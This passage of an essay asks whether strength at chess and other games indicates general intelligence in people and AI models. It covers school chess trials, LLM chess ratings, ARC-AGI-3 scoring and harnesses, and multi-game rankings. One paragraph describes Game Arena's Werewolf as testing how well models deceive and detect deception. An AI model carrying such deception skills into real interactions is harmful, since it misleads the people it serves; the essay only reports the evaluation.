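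Nearly all of the studies compared chess pupils with a passive control group, pupils who carried on with their normal lessons. This is a weakness because a new activity with an enthusiastic instructor may raise scores for a while whatever it teaches, and teachers may expect more of the children taking part. An active control group, which spends the same time on another new activity, allows for these effects. Longer courses could have produced more enthusiasm as well as more chess skill, so the trend with duration doesn't show that chess itself raised the scores.

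In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) compared chess with music lessons and memory training and showed how much the results depend on the choice of control group.

| Training | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | Nearly all studies | 0.10, from one study |

The effects are in standard deviations. Memory training improved the children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44, even compared with active controls, but the benefit didn't extend far beyond those tasks.

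### Better-controlled trials

Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments in Italy, which they report in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In one, 233 pupils either had 25 hours of lessons in chess or checkers, or carried on as normal. All took a six-question mathematics test before and after. Average scores on the second test, adjusted for age and earlier scores, were 1.64 for the chess group, 1.75 for the checkers group and 1.83 for the control group. Chance alone could easily have produced differences of this size.

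The other experiment had 52 pupils and used Go in place of checkers. Here the games replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60.

These experiments had the right kind of control group but too few classes to detect a small benefit reliably. The larger one compared only 11 classes, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The smaller one used random assignment but had only one class per activity, so a difference between classes could come from the pupils or the classroom as easily as from the game. The mathematics test was also hard for these children, most of whom solved only one or two questions.

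The English trial had the opposite strengths. *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) followed 4,009 pupils in 100 schools. The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Chess in schools and community*, specifies random assignment of whole schools, which prevents chess pupils from teaching the game to a control class in the same school. Children aged nine and ten had up to 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils' scores in national examinations showed no evidence of any benefit in mathematics, science or reading, or among pupils from poorer families.

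The lack of an active control group should have made chess look better, so it strengthens the negative result. The year's delay is a more serious limitation, because a gain could have faded before the examinations, although a benefit that faded within a year is unlikely to have been an increase in general ability. Sala and Gobet also point out that the scores could not have shown much improvement if many pupils were already near the top of the examination scale.

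The teachers in the English trial were very positive about the effect of chess on pupils' skills and behaviour, and half of the pupils said they liked the lessons a lot. The examination results do not support the teachers' impression, at least for schoolwork, which is why testimonials from chess classes are weak evidence.

*Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a more recent American trial presented in April 2026, randomly assigned 42 classrooms in four schools with many low-income pupils to chess instruction or a control group. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons that explicitly linked chess to mathematical topics such as patterns, geometry and graphs. Their overall advantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, since chance alone would produce one as large about 6 to 8% of the time. Some combinations of school year and topic showed clear gains, but such results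 can turn up when researchers examine several subgroups, and they may not replicate. Even if they do, the course taught some mathematics as well as chess, so the chess may not have been necessary for the benefit.

Years of serious chess might raise general ability even if 30 hours of lessons, which only make a beginner, do not. No school trial can test this. But if years of play did raise general ability, we would expect the link between chess skill and ability to be stronger among experienced players. Burgoyne and colleagues found it was weaker, though the narrow range of ratings among those players may explain part of the difference.

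### Why machines need not follow the human pattern

Even the modest correlation between game skill and general ability in people depends on the fact that they all have the same kind of brain and learn chess with the memory, attention and reasoning they use for everything else. Some people practise more than others, but no one can play as many games as AlphaZero did in training.

A simple model shows what this does to the correlation. Suppose that chess skill is the sum of a general ability $G$ and a chess-specific part $S$, and that skill at some other task is the sum of the same $G$ and a part $T$ specific to that task. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between the two skills is

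$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\sqrt{(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(S))(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(T))}}.$$

In a simple model, chess skill and intelligence test scores are each the sum of general ability and an independent part specific to that measure. If each specific part has three times the variance of general ability, the correlation between chess skill and test scores is 0.25, about what Burgoyne and colleagues found. If the chess-specific part instead has 99 times the variance of general ability, as it might if programmers could add chess skill to some players and not to others, the correlation falls to 0.05, although general ability contributes as much to each player's chess as before.

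Among machines, game strength can even correlate negatively with other abilities. In a group made up of Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero and two large language models, the engines win easily at chess but, unlike the language models, can't summarise a letter. Without the engines, the correlation might become positive, because language models have more in common with one another. There is no natural population of machines, so the correlation always depends on which systems the researcher chooses.

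Of all machines, language models allow the closest comparison with people. They share a basic design with one another and learn from similar text, and the same model plays chess, answers questions and writes code. If game strength indicates general ability in any group of machines, it should do so in language models.

### How well language models play chess

Until recently, many language models could not reliably beat a chess opponent that picked its moves at random. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested models against such an opponent and found that many state-of-the-art systems struggled to finish their games or to win consistently.

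Some of these failures had little to do with choosing good moves. The project's leaderboard, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, also counts a model's wrong replies per thousand moves. A reply counts as wrong if the model ignores the required format or picks an illegal move despite being given a list of the legal ones.

*LLM Chess* reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do clearly better at chess than other language models. In September 2025 Maxim Saplin, who runs its leaderboard, added a note to his article *Can LLMs Play Chess?* saying that the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, could beat an average player on chess.com. He estimated their ratings from games against a chess engine set to different strengths.

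By late 2026 the best models played chess at the level of a good amateur. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates how models would rate in long games on Lichess, using some engines as fixed points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is eleventh on the list. The table shows it with some of the entries ranked near it.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal moves |
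|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (medium effort) | 2018 | 1803–2234 | 11 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 2003 | 1638–2367 | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (medium effort) | 1889 | 1695–2083 | 30 | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |

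Any rating between 1895 and 2083 falls within the intervals for all six models, so their order within this group means very little. A rating of 2000 on Lichess is also not the same as 2000 in an international tournament.

The small percentages in the last column add up over a game. Astra's legal-move rate of 99.5% means one illegal attempt in every 200 moves. If the errors fell at random, about 18% of its games would contain at least one, assuming 40 moves a game. For Claude Fable 5.2 the figure would be 52%. Under ChessBench LLM's rules, a model may retry after one illegal move but loses the game after a second. If the count runs over the whole game, this would lose Astra about 2% of its games and Fable about 16%. These figures are rough because illegal moves probably cluster in confusing positions. But people who play at this level hardly ever attempt an illegal move, and the models' mistakes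 suggest that they sometimes lose track of the board.

The small transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, about 900 points above Astra's rating. Blitz and longer games have separate rating pools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The transformer can only estimate the chance of winning a chess game, whereas Astra has thousands of abilities, so ranking the two by chess strength would put the much less general system far ahead.

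### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 to compare how well general-purpose models play several games. The chess site Chessdom listed eight entrants for the first chess event, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The models received the position as text and had no chess software to help them or check that their moves were legal.

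The event included a three-day knockout tournament, which o3 won, and a separate ranking based on at least 40 games between each pair of models, mostly played without an audience. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reports that the knockout was seeded from earlier test matches. The ranking is better evidence than the knockout. With eight entrants, each model would play at least 280 games, enough to place it within about 40 rating points of its true level in that pool. Forty games against a single opponent would leave an uncertainty of more than 100 points.

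In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that players in both games have to act on incomplete information, as people usually do in the real world. In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the werewolves through conversation, while the werewolves try to mislead them. Each model plays both sides, so the game tests how well it can deceive and detect deception.

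Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf at that point. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that they held the top places in every ranking, but Kelly's announcement gives no poker result, and the poker final was still two days away.

The same two models won in very different games, which is some evidence of a common ability. If two rankings of ten models were unrelated, the same pair would lead both only once in 45 times. But these two models come from one company and presumably share much of their training, so they are likely to finish near each other in any ranking. Their repeated success is therefore closer to one coincidence than two. A proper test would compare the whole order of models across all three games, preferably with only one model from each family.

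Kelly makes a stronger claim for Werewolf, that it tests the communication and negotiation skills AI agents will need to work with people in companies. This may be true, but a Werewolf ranking can't establish it, because the models play against other language models, which may be easy to fool in ways that colleagues are not. Kelly also takes the models' written reasoning about chess, which mentions pawn structure and king safety, as a sign that they play somewhat as people do. But chess books are full of these terms, so a model could repeat them without using them to choose its move.

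### Chess scores and other scores

The research organisation Epoch AI includes chess among its tests of general-purpose models, though it thinks chess has little broader significance. Its *Chess Puzzles* contains 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. Epoch AI generated the positions with a program and hasn't published them elsewhere, so models can't have memorised the answers from other sources. It values the puzzles because they plausibly test spatial reasoning and planning, and are much simpler to run than a video game.

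A hundred puzzles can separate models only roughly. If one model solves 45 and another 55, the difference could easily be chance. The puzzles also don't test whether a model can keep track of the board over a long game, because it chooses only one move in each position. A model could do well on them and still lose games by making illegal moves.

The simplest way to relate chess to other abilities would be to score many models on chess and on a broad set of other tests, then calculate the correlation. It would almost certainly be positive, but very likely misleading, because newer models tend to be better at most things. For example, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, found that OpenAI's successive models got steadily better at judging whether unfamiliar games were fair. Any two scores that rise over time will correlate across models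 of different ages, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary across children of different ages.

*LLM Chess* provides the best evidence that chess skill goes with wider ability in language models, because it finds a gap between reasoning models and other models that resembles the gap on other tests of complex reasoning. But this doesn't show whether chess skill and wider ability go together within each group. If every reasoning model beats every other model at both chess and mathematics, the overall correlation will be high even if the reasoning models that are better at chess are no better at mathematics.

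ChessBench LLM's ratings suggest that chess strength and general ability are only loosely linked among recent models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, ten months before GPT-6 Astra, yet Astra's rating is only 33 points higher. That difference corresponds to an expected score of about 55% and is well within the margin of error. Within Google's Flash series, version 3.6 has a lower rating than 3.5. This comparison is imprecise because one version played 11 games and the other 30, but it gives no sign that chess strength rises steadily with each release.

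A weak model may lose at chess by making illegal moves because it can't follow instructions or remember what it has just written. Those failings will hurt it on many other tests too, so among weak models, chess scores may track general ability partly because they measure basic reliability. Among models that make almost no illegal moves, reliability affects scores much less, and differences in chess-specific training may matter more. A developer who added millions of annotated games to a model's training could raise its chess rating without changing its other abilities much, and no one could tell this from ratings alone.

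### Training a model on games

Researchers can train a language model on a game and test it on mathematics before and after to see whether its score rises. They cannot do this with a chess engine, which has no way to express the answer to an algebra problem.

Such an experiment needs a control, like the checkers lessons in the school trials. A second copy of the same model should receive the same amount of training on something else, such as ordinary mathematics problems or simple puzzles. Without that comparison, a gain could come from almost any further training. Music lessons appeared to help by a quarter of a standard deviation until researchers compared them with another activity.

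Language models have an equivalent of the placebo effect. Game training may teach a model to work for longer before replying, or to finish with an answer in the required form, and either could raise its mathematics score without improving its reasoning. One way to check is to give the original model more time and clearer instructions, then see how much of the trained model's advantage remains.

The source of the game data matters too. A weaker model that learns from a stronger model's explanations of good chess moves may pick up a habit of careful step-by-step reasoning in words, which explanations of any subject could teach. The American chess course with mathematics built into its lessons raises a similar problem. A fair comparison would train the weaker model on the same stronger model's explanations of some other subject.

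Self-play avoids that problem because no stronger teacher supplies the reasoning. If a language model played only against itself and then improved at unrelated mathematics more than a copy given equal training without the game, that would be good evidence of far transfer. It would still be evidence about the effect of training on that game, not about playing strength, because a model could gain a great deal from the practice and remain a mediocre player, while a much stronger player gained nothing.

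## Testing general intelligence with many unfamiliar games

Strength at one game may show only skill at that game, so researchers can test a system on many games instead. They can score it on a large and varied set, or give it games that are new to it and measure how fast it learns. Both approaches combine results from many games, so researchers have to decide which games to include and how much each should count.

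### Averaging over every environment

Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" didn't specify the domains. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed including every environment a computer could simulate.

In their definition, an environment is a program that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. Write $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. The agent's intelligence is

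$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever it pulls a lever. In the second, it has to continue a pattern of flashing lights. In the third, it plays chess.

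| Environment | K | Weight | Chess engine's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lights | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.2 |

The engine scores 1/32, or about 0.03. The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.075 + 0.006, or about 0.31, although it is poor at chess.

A real program for chess would be much longer than 5 bits. At 3,000 bits, its weight would be less than $10^{-900}$, and the difference between a beginner and a perfect player would barely affect the total. So the formula stops a narrow chess program from counting as intelligent, but it also gives negligible weight to almost any particular task that people care about.

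The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs it. On a machine with chess as a built-in instruction, chess might take 1 bit, the lever 5 and the lights 6. The engine would then score 0.5 and the generalist 0.14, reversing their order even though neither agent has changed.

A translator between two machines adds only a fixed number of bits, so the choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes. A thousand extra bits make little difference to the compressed length of a genome, but they can change a weight in the formula for $\Upsilon$ by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

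Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives a very short program to an environment that rewards an agent only while it does exactly what the favoured agent would do, and never again after the first deviation. They used the same idea to give a very low score to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, and concluded that the Legg-Hutter measure is entirely subjective.

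Excluding such rigged machines deals with the extreme cases, but there is no agreed natural machine, and no proof that the reasonable candidates would rank agents in the same order. Nobody can calculate the scores to check, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. In practice, people who build tests have to choose the tasks themselves.

### Discounting practice and built-in knowledge

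The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection to tests of skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited time to write rules by hand, can make a system as skilled at a task as they like. A lookup table with the right move for every position would play perfect chess, but its skill would come from whoever filled it in, and it would be useless for anything else.

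Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gets out of the knowledge and experience it receives. Leaving out the weights he gives to tasks and training courses, his formula has the form

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are what the system knew about the task before training, and experience is the relevant information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the solution to the test differs a lot from anything that would have solved the training examples. Suppose two players start with equally little knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 500 games and the other after 5 million. They rank equally on a rating list, but the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure.

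People also have priors, from evolution and childhood, about objects, space and other people's intentions. Chollet therefore built tests that need only this shared "core knowledge", so that neither a person nor a machine gains much from studying beforehand.

His discount for practice is right only for some purposes. Someone hiring a translator cares how good the translations are, not how many years the translator studied. Likewise, a system that has practised a dangerous skill 44 million times is as dangerous as one that learned it in an afternoon. But the discount makes sense for measuring general intelligence, which includes doing well at unfamiliar tasks, where a system has no practice to rely on.

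### New rules and new games

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game only just before playing, so its programmer can't build in a strategy for that game. Researchers at Stanford set up the field and wrote a logical language for stating the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) used it in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* to test whether language models can work out what a set of rules implies.

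Researchers gave four models the rules of 35 games. In the easiest task, a model saw a position and the players' moves and had to write the complete next position, which a simulator checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.6%, GPT-OSS 120B 80.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3%. Listing the legal moves was harder, and accuracy fell when a model had to follow several moves in a row.

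In chess, Llama's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 97.3% on average, but only 15% met the strict standard of getting the whole position right. Most of a chess position stays the same after a move, so a model can score well on overlap by copying the previous position. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the whole position right 85% of the time, would have only a 20% chance of tracking ten moves in a row without a mistake if its errors were independent.

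Świechowski and colleagues also replaced meaningful names in the rules with random strings or unrelated words, to see whether models relied on recognising words such as "rook" or "board". Three of the four models did well in most experiments. But a model can follow rules perfectly and still play badly, so these results concern only one of the abilities a good player needs.

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested actual play. They reject drawing games from a universal distribution like Legg and Hutter's, because most of the weight would go to games that nobody would build or enjoy. They propose sampling from all the games that people design for one another. They argue that games are miniatures of real activities and teach skills that people need, so a machine that could learn any human game would have most of the abilities required in the human world.

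As a first step, they sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and kept popular ones that a program classified as suitable for conversion. A language model rewrote 100 of them as simple browser games, and human testers asked for corrections. 106 people each played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100. They were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game every second to let them choose their next moves.

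The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. All the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which depends heavily on the worst results. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 and raised any score below 1 to 1. Models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and usually scored 10 to 30 on the rest. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 30 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 9 but an ordinary average of about 20. If the minimum were 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would fall to about 4. The models were clearly far behind people on any of these scales, but the size of the gap also depends on the type of average and the minimum score.

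Ying and colleagues also kept only games that people could reasonably play within a few minutes and that needed little specialist knowledge, which excludes poker and any long strategy game. They acknowledge that their 100 games are all casual digital games, a small part of the range of games they want to sample.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ideas led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI, run by a foundation he co-founded. The first two used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For the third, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a studio built 135 small games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click. The player has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over a series of increasingly hard levels.

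To keep the games different from one another, the designers compared program lengths, an approach that recalls Legg and Hutter's. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them solved it completely.

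Scores depend on how many actions a player uses. If a strong but typical human needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, level 5 is worth five times as much as level 1. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%, while one that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The formula rewards understanding a game quickly more than finishing it with many extra actions, as Chollet's definition would suggest.

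In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, which model developers can't see, with 0.50%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores come from what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees each turn. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets each model carry forward whatever notes it writes. Most of the rise must therefore come from the models. Records of Astra's games show it writing compact notes in a private shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned sequence of actions. Opus 5 had also started to turn the games into algebra.

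Some of the improvement could reflect training on similar games. The foundation warned in its paper that a company can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them, and said this had probably happened, perhaps by accident, with the first two ARC tests. As evidence, it cited a model that used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it. The foundation deliberately made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the 25 public ones, which makes such training harder but doesn't rule it out.

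### Why another harness gave 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games. ARC Prize got this result with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's developer supplies.

OpenAI had explained the difference five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models reason privately before they answer. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long record and continues from the summary.

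| Model | Games | Notes only | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra's 99.9% required both a better model and a better memory. With much the same memory features, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

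People disagree about which score better measures general ability. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and a shared harness makes it easy to compare companies. In March the foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses, because one that researchers had written with a few of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. That argument doesn't apply to keeping a model's reasoning between moves, which is an ordinary feature of OpenAI's products and gives the model no advice about the games. Human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people.

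With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI benefits if that number is low, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising given how ARC Prize selected the games.

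The score counts actions but not the computation used to choose them, so all of Deep Blue's searching would count as no actions. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if it covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. The score also controls for experience within the game but not for what a model learned in training, so it covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

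ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Its reason is that the games are small and deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

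### Do models still fail at unseen games?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that an LLM playing a game it hasn't seen faces "almost certain failure". According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they reason that designers fit games to human intuition and that players have years of experience with objects, experience that machines lack. One game-playing program needed four million keyboard inputs, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours.

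"Almost certain failure" no longer describes the best models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show this, and so do the results from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 20 new text games whose rules are hidden and often perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each system played a game five or ten times in a row and could learn from earlier attempts. On a common scale for all the games, Claude Opus 5.5's best attempts averaged 80.1 and Astra's 76.2.

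Between 21 and 30 students also played each game. The best student's score in each game averaged 84.3 across the games, and Li and colleagues conclude that top human players beat the models. This comparison favours the students, because Li and colleagues picked the best of more than 20 people after seeing the scores, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1, slightly below both models. Over all attempts, including the early ones, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the best students averaged 53.5.

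The students learned differently from the AI systems. The best students improved by about 7.3 points per attempt, against 5.2 for Opus 5.5, and the top three tried more varied strategies. Those three immediately followed a bad attempt with a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI systems. Some models depended on surface details. When the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell from 4.1 to 3.5.

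Togelius and his colleagues make a stronger claim, which these results don't address. They propose that a model should learn to win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without prior training on them, in about the time a person would need. They say the field is nowhere near this. Text games and coloured grids don't include fast movement, three-dimensional scenes or stories that take 50 hours to finish.

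AI GameStore is the closest thing to their test. The models tested on it did badly, but they were older ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But that is one success, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one. Running Astra or Opus 5.5 on the 100 GameStore games would be much more informative.

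### How much each game should count

Any average over games needs weights. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* when they combined results from ten games on Game Arena. They had 147,015 matches between 39 models at chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, bargaining, a word-association game and a coin-collecting game. The models already know many of these games, so the matches test breadth more than learning.

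Scores in different games have different units, so the researchers reduced every match to a win, draw or loss. They then fitted one Elo rating per model to the matches from all ten games. Poker supplied 29,932 of the matches and chess 8,838, so without weighting, poker would have counted more than three times as much as chess. The researchers divided the weight of each match by the number of matches in its game so that all ten games counted equally.

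Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon on 361, Claude Fable 5.2 on 356 and GPT-6 Astra on 313. GPT-6 Luna was last on 78. The Elo formula gives Carbon an expected score of about 88% against Luna in an average game.

Testing models on several games can show differences that a single game hides. Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash were about equal at chess on ChessBench LLM's list, but over the ten games Astra is 112 points ahead, which gives it an expected score of 66% against Flash. An average can also hide differences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same overall rating in the first round of results, but Opus won their matches at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Someone using their chess result to predict the winner at the other board games would have picked the wrong model.

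Equal weights are also a choice. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, so such games make up half of the total. Suppose one model scores 60% against another in those five games and 40% in the other five. The two models are level overall. If the organisers added five more board games of the same kind, the first model would lead with 53%, though neither model had changed. Leike and Hutter's objection therefore applies in practice too, with the list of games in place of the reference machine.

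Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results. By my reading of their rank correlations, each reversed the order of only 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and at least four of the top five stayed there. This suggests that the ranking depends little on how the results are combined, but all six methods used the same ten games. The researchers acknowledge that they weighted the games equally even though some may be redundant, and that they assumed one number can summarise a model's strength in all of them.

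A different set of games offers a harder check. Eight models appear both in this ranking and in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Model | New games with hidden rules (average best score) | Ten-game rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 313 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 248 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 201 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 222 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 222 |
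| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 134 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 87 |

The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.86, which is decent evidence that something common to these models helps with both familiar and unfamiliar games. Much of that evidence comes from the two weakest models, though. Without them the correlation is 0.66, and two random orderings of six models would agree at least that well about one time in eleven. The harness also affects scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new games rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when Li and colleagues ran it in OpenAI's own coding software.

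### Breadth without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should measure breadth of performance instead of intelligence. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and with their results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Models that did better on ARC often didn't do better on the other measures. This is a fair reason to be cautious about ARC, but votes also reflect tone and length, so a weak link between ARC scores and LMArena rankings doesn't prove that ARC measures nothing general.

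Their main argument is conceptual. Tests of intelligence, they say, usually combine three assumptions, namely that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks is the right one (stability), and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results (realism). They keep only generality. If $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, and $Q$ gives the probability of meeting each task, then its generality is

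$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)].$$

This is a sensible thing to measure, and it needs no theory of the mind. But it has the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum, with $Q$ in place of $2^{-K}$. We still have to decide which tasks belong in $Q$ and how likely each should be, even if we don't use the word "intelligence".

Dhar and colleagues recognise that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how a system's successes spread along a scale of difficulty, and call a narrower spread more general. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The measure therefore has to be reported together with the difficulty of the tasks the system can solve.

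Giving up realism also makes it harder to learn about other tasks from games. If a common ability produces good results at many games, a high average is a reason to expect success at a new task that draws on the same ability. Without that assumption, the average describes only the tasks in $Q$, so a researcher who wanted to know about performance at running a shop would have to include that task in the sample.

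No set of games obviously represents the full range of tasks that general intelligence covers. AI GameStore's games had to be enjoyable, short and easy to score. ARC-AGI-3's are deterministic, and most of the ten on Game Arena have a winner and a loser. These sets differ a good deal from one another, which improves on testing with chess alone, but every game in them has rules that a computer can run and a result that it can calculate, because automatic testing requires both. Adding more games reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for a kind of task that the sample always leaves out, such as a shopkeeper's decision about whether a month's extra takings are worth the lost goodwill.

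## How superhuman strength holds up when the conditions of play change

A rating summarises results against opponents who try to play well, from an equal start. Researchers and hobbyists have changed those conditions by training opponents to exploit a single program, setting up unusual positions and removing some of the stronger side's pieces. Under these conditions, an engine's lead over people can shrink, disappear or reverse.

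### An opponent trained against one program

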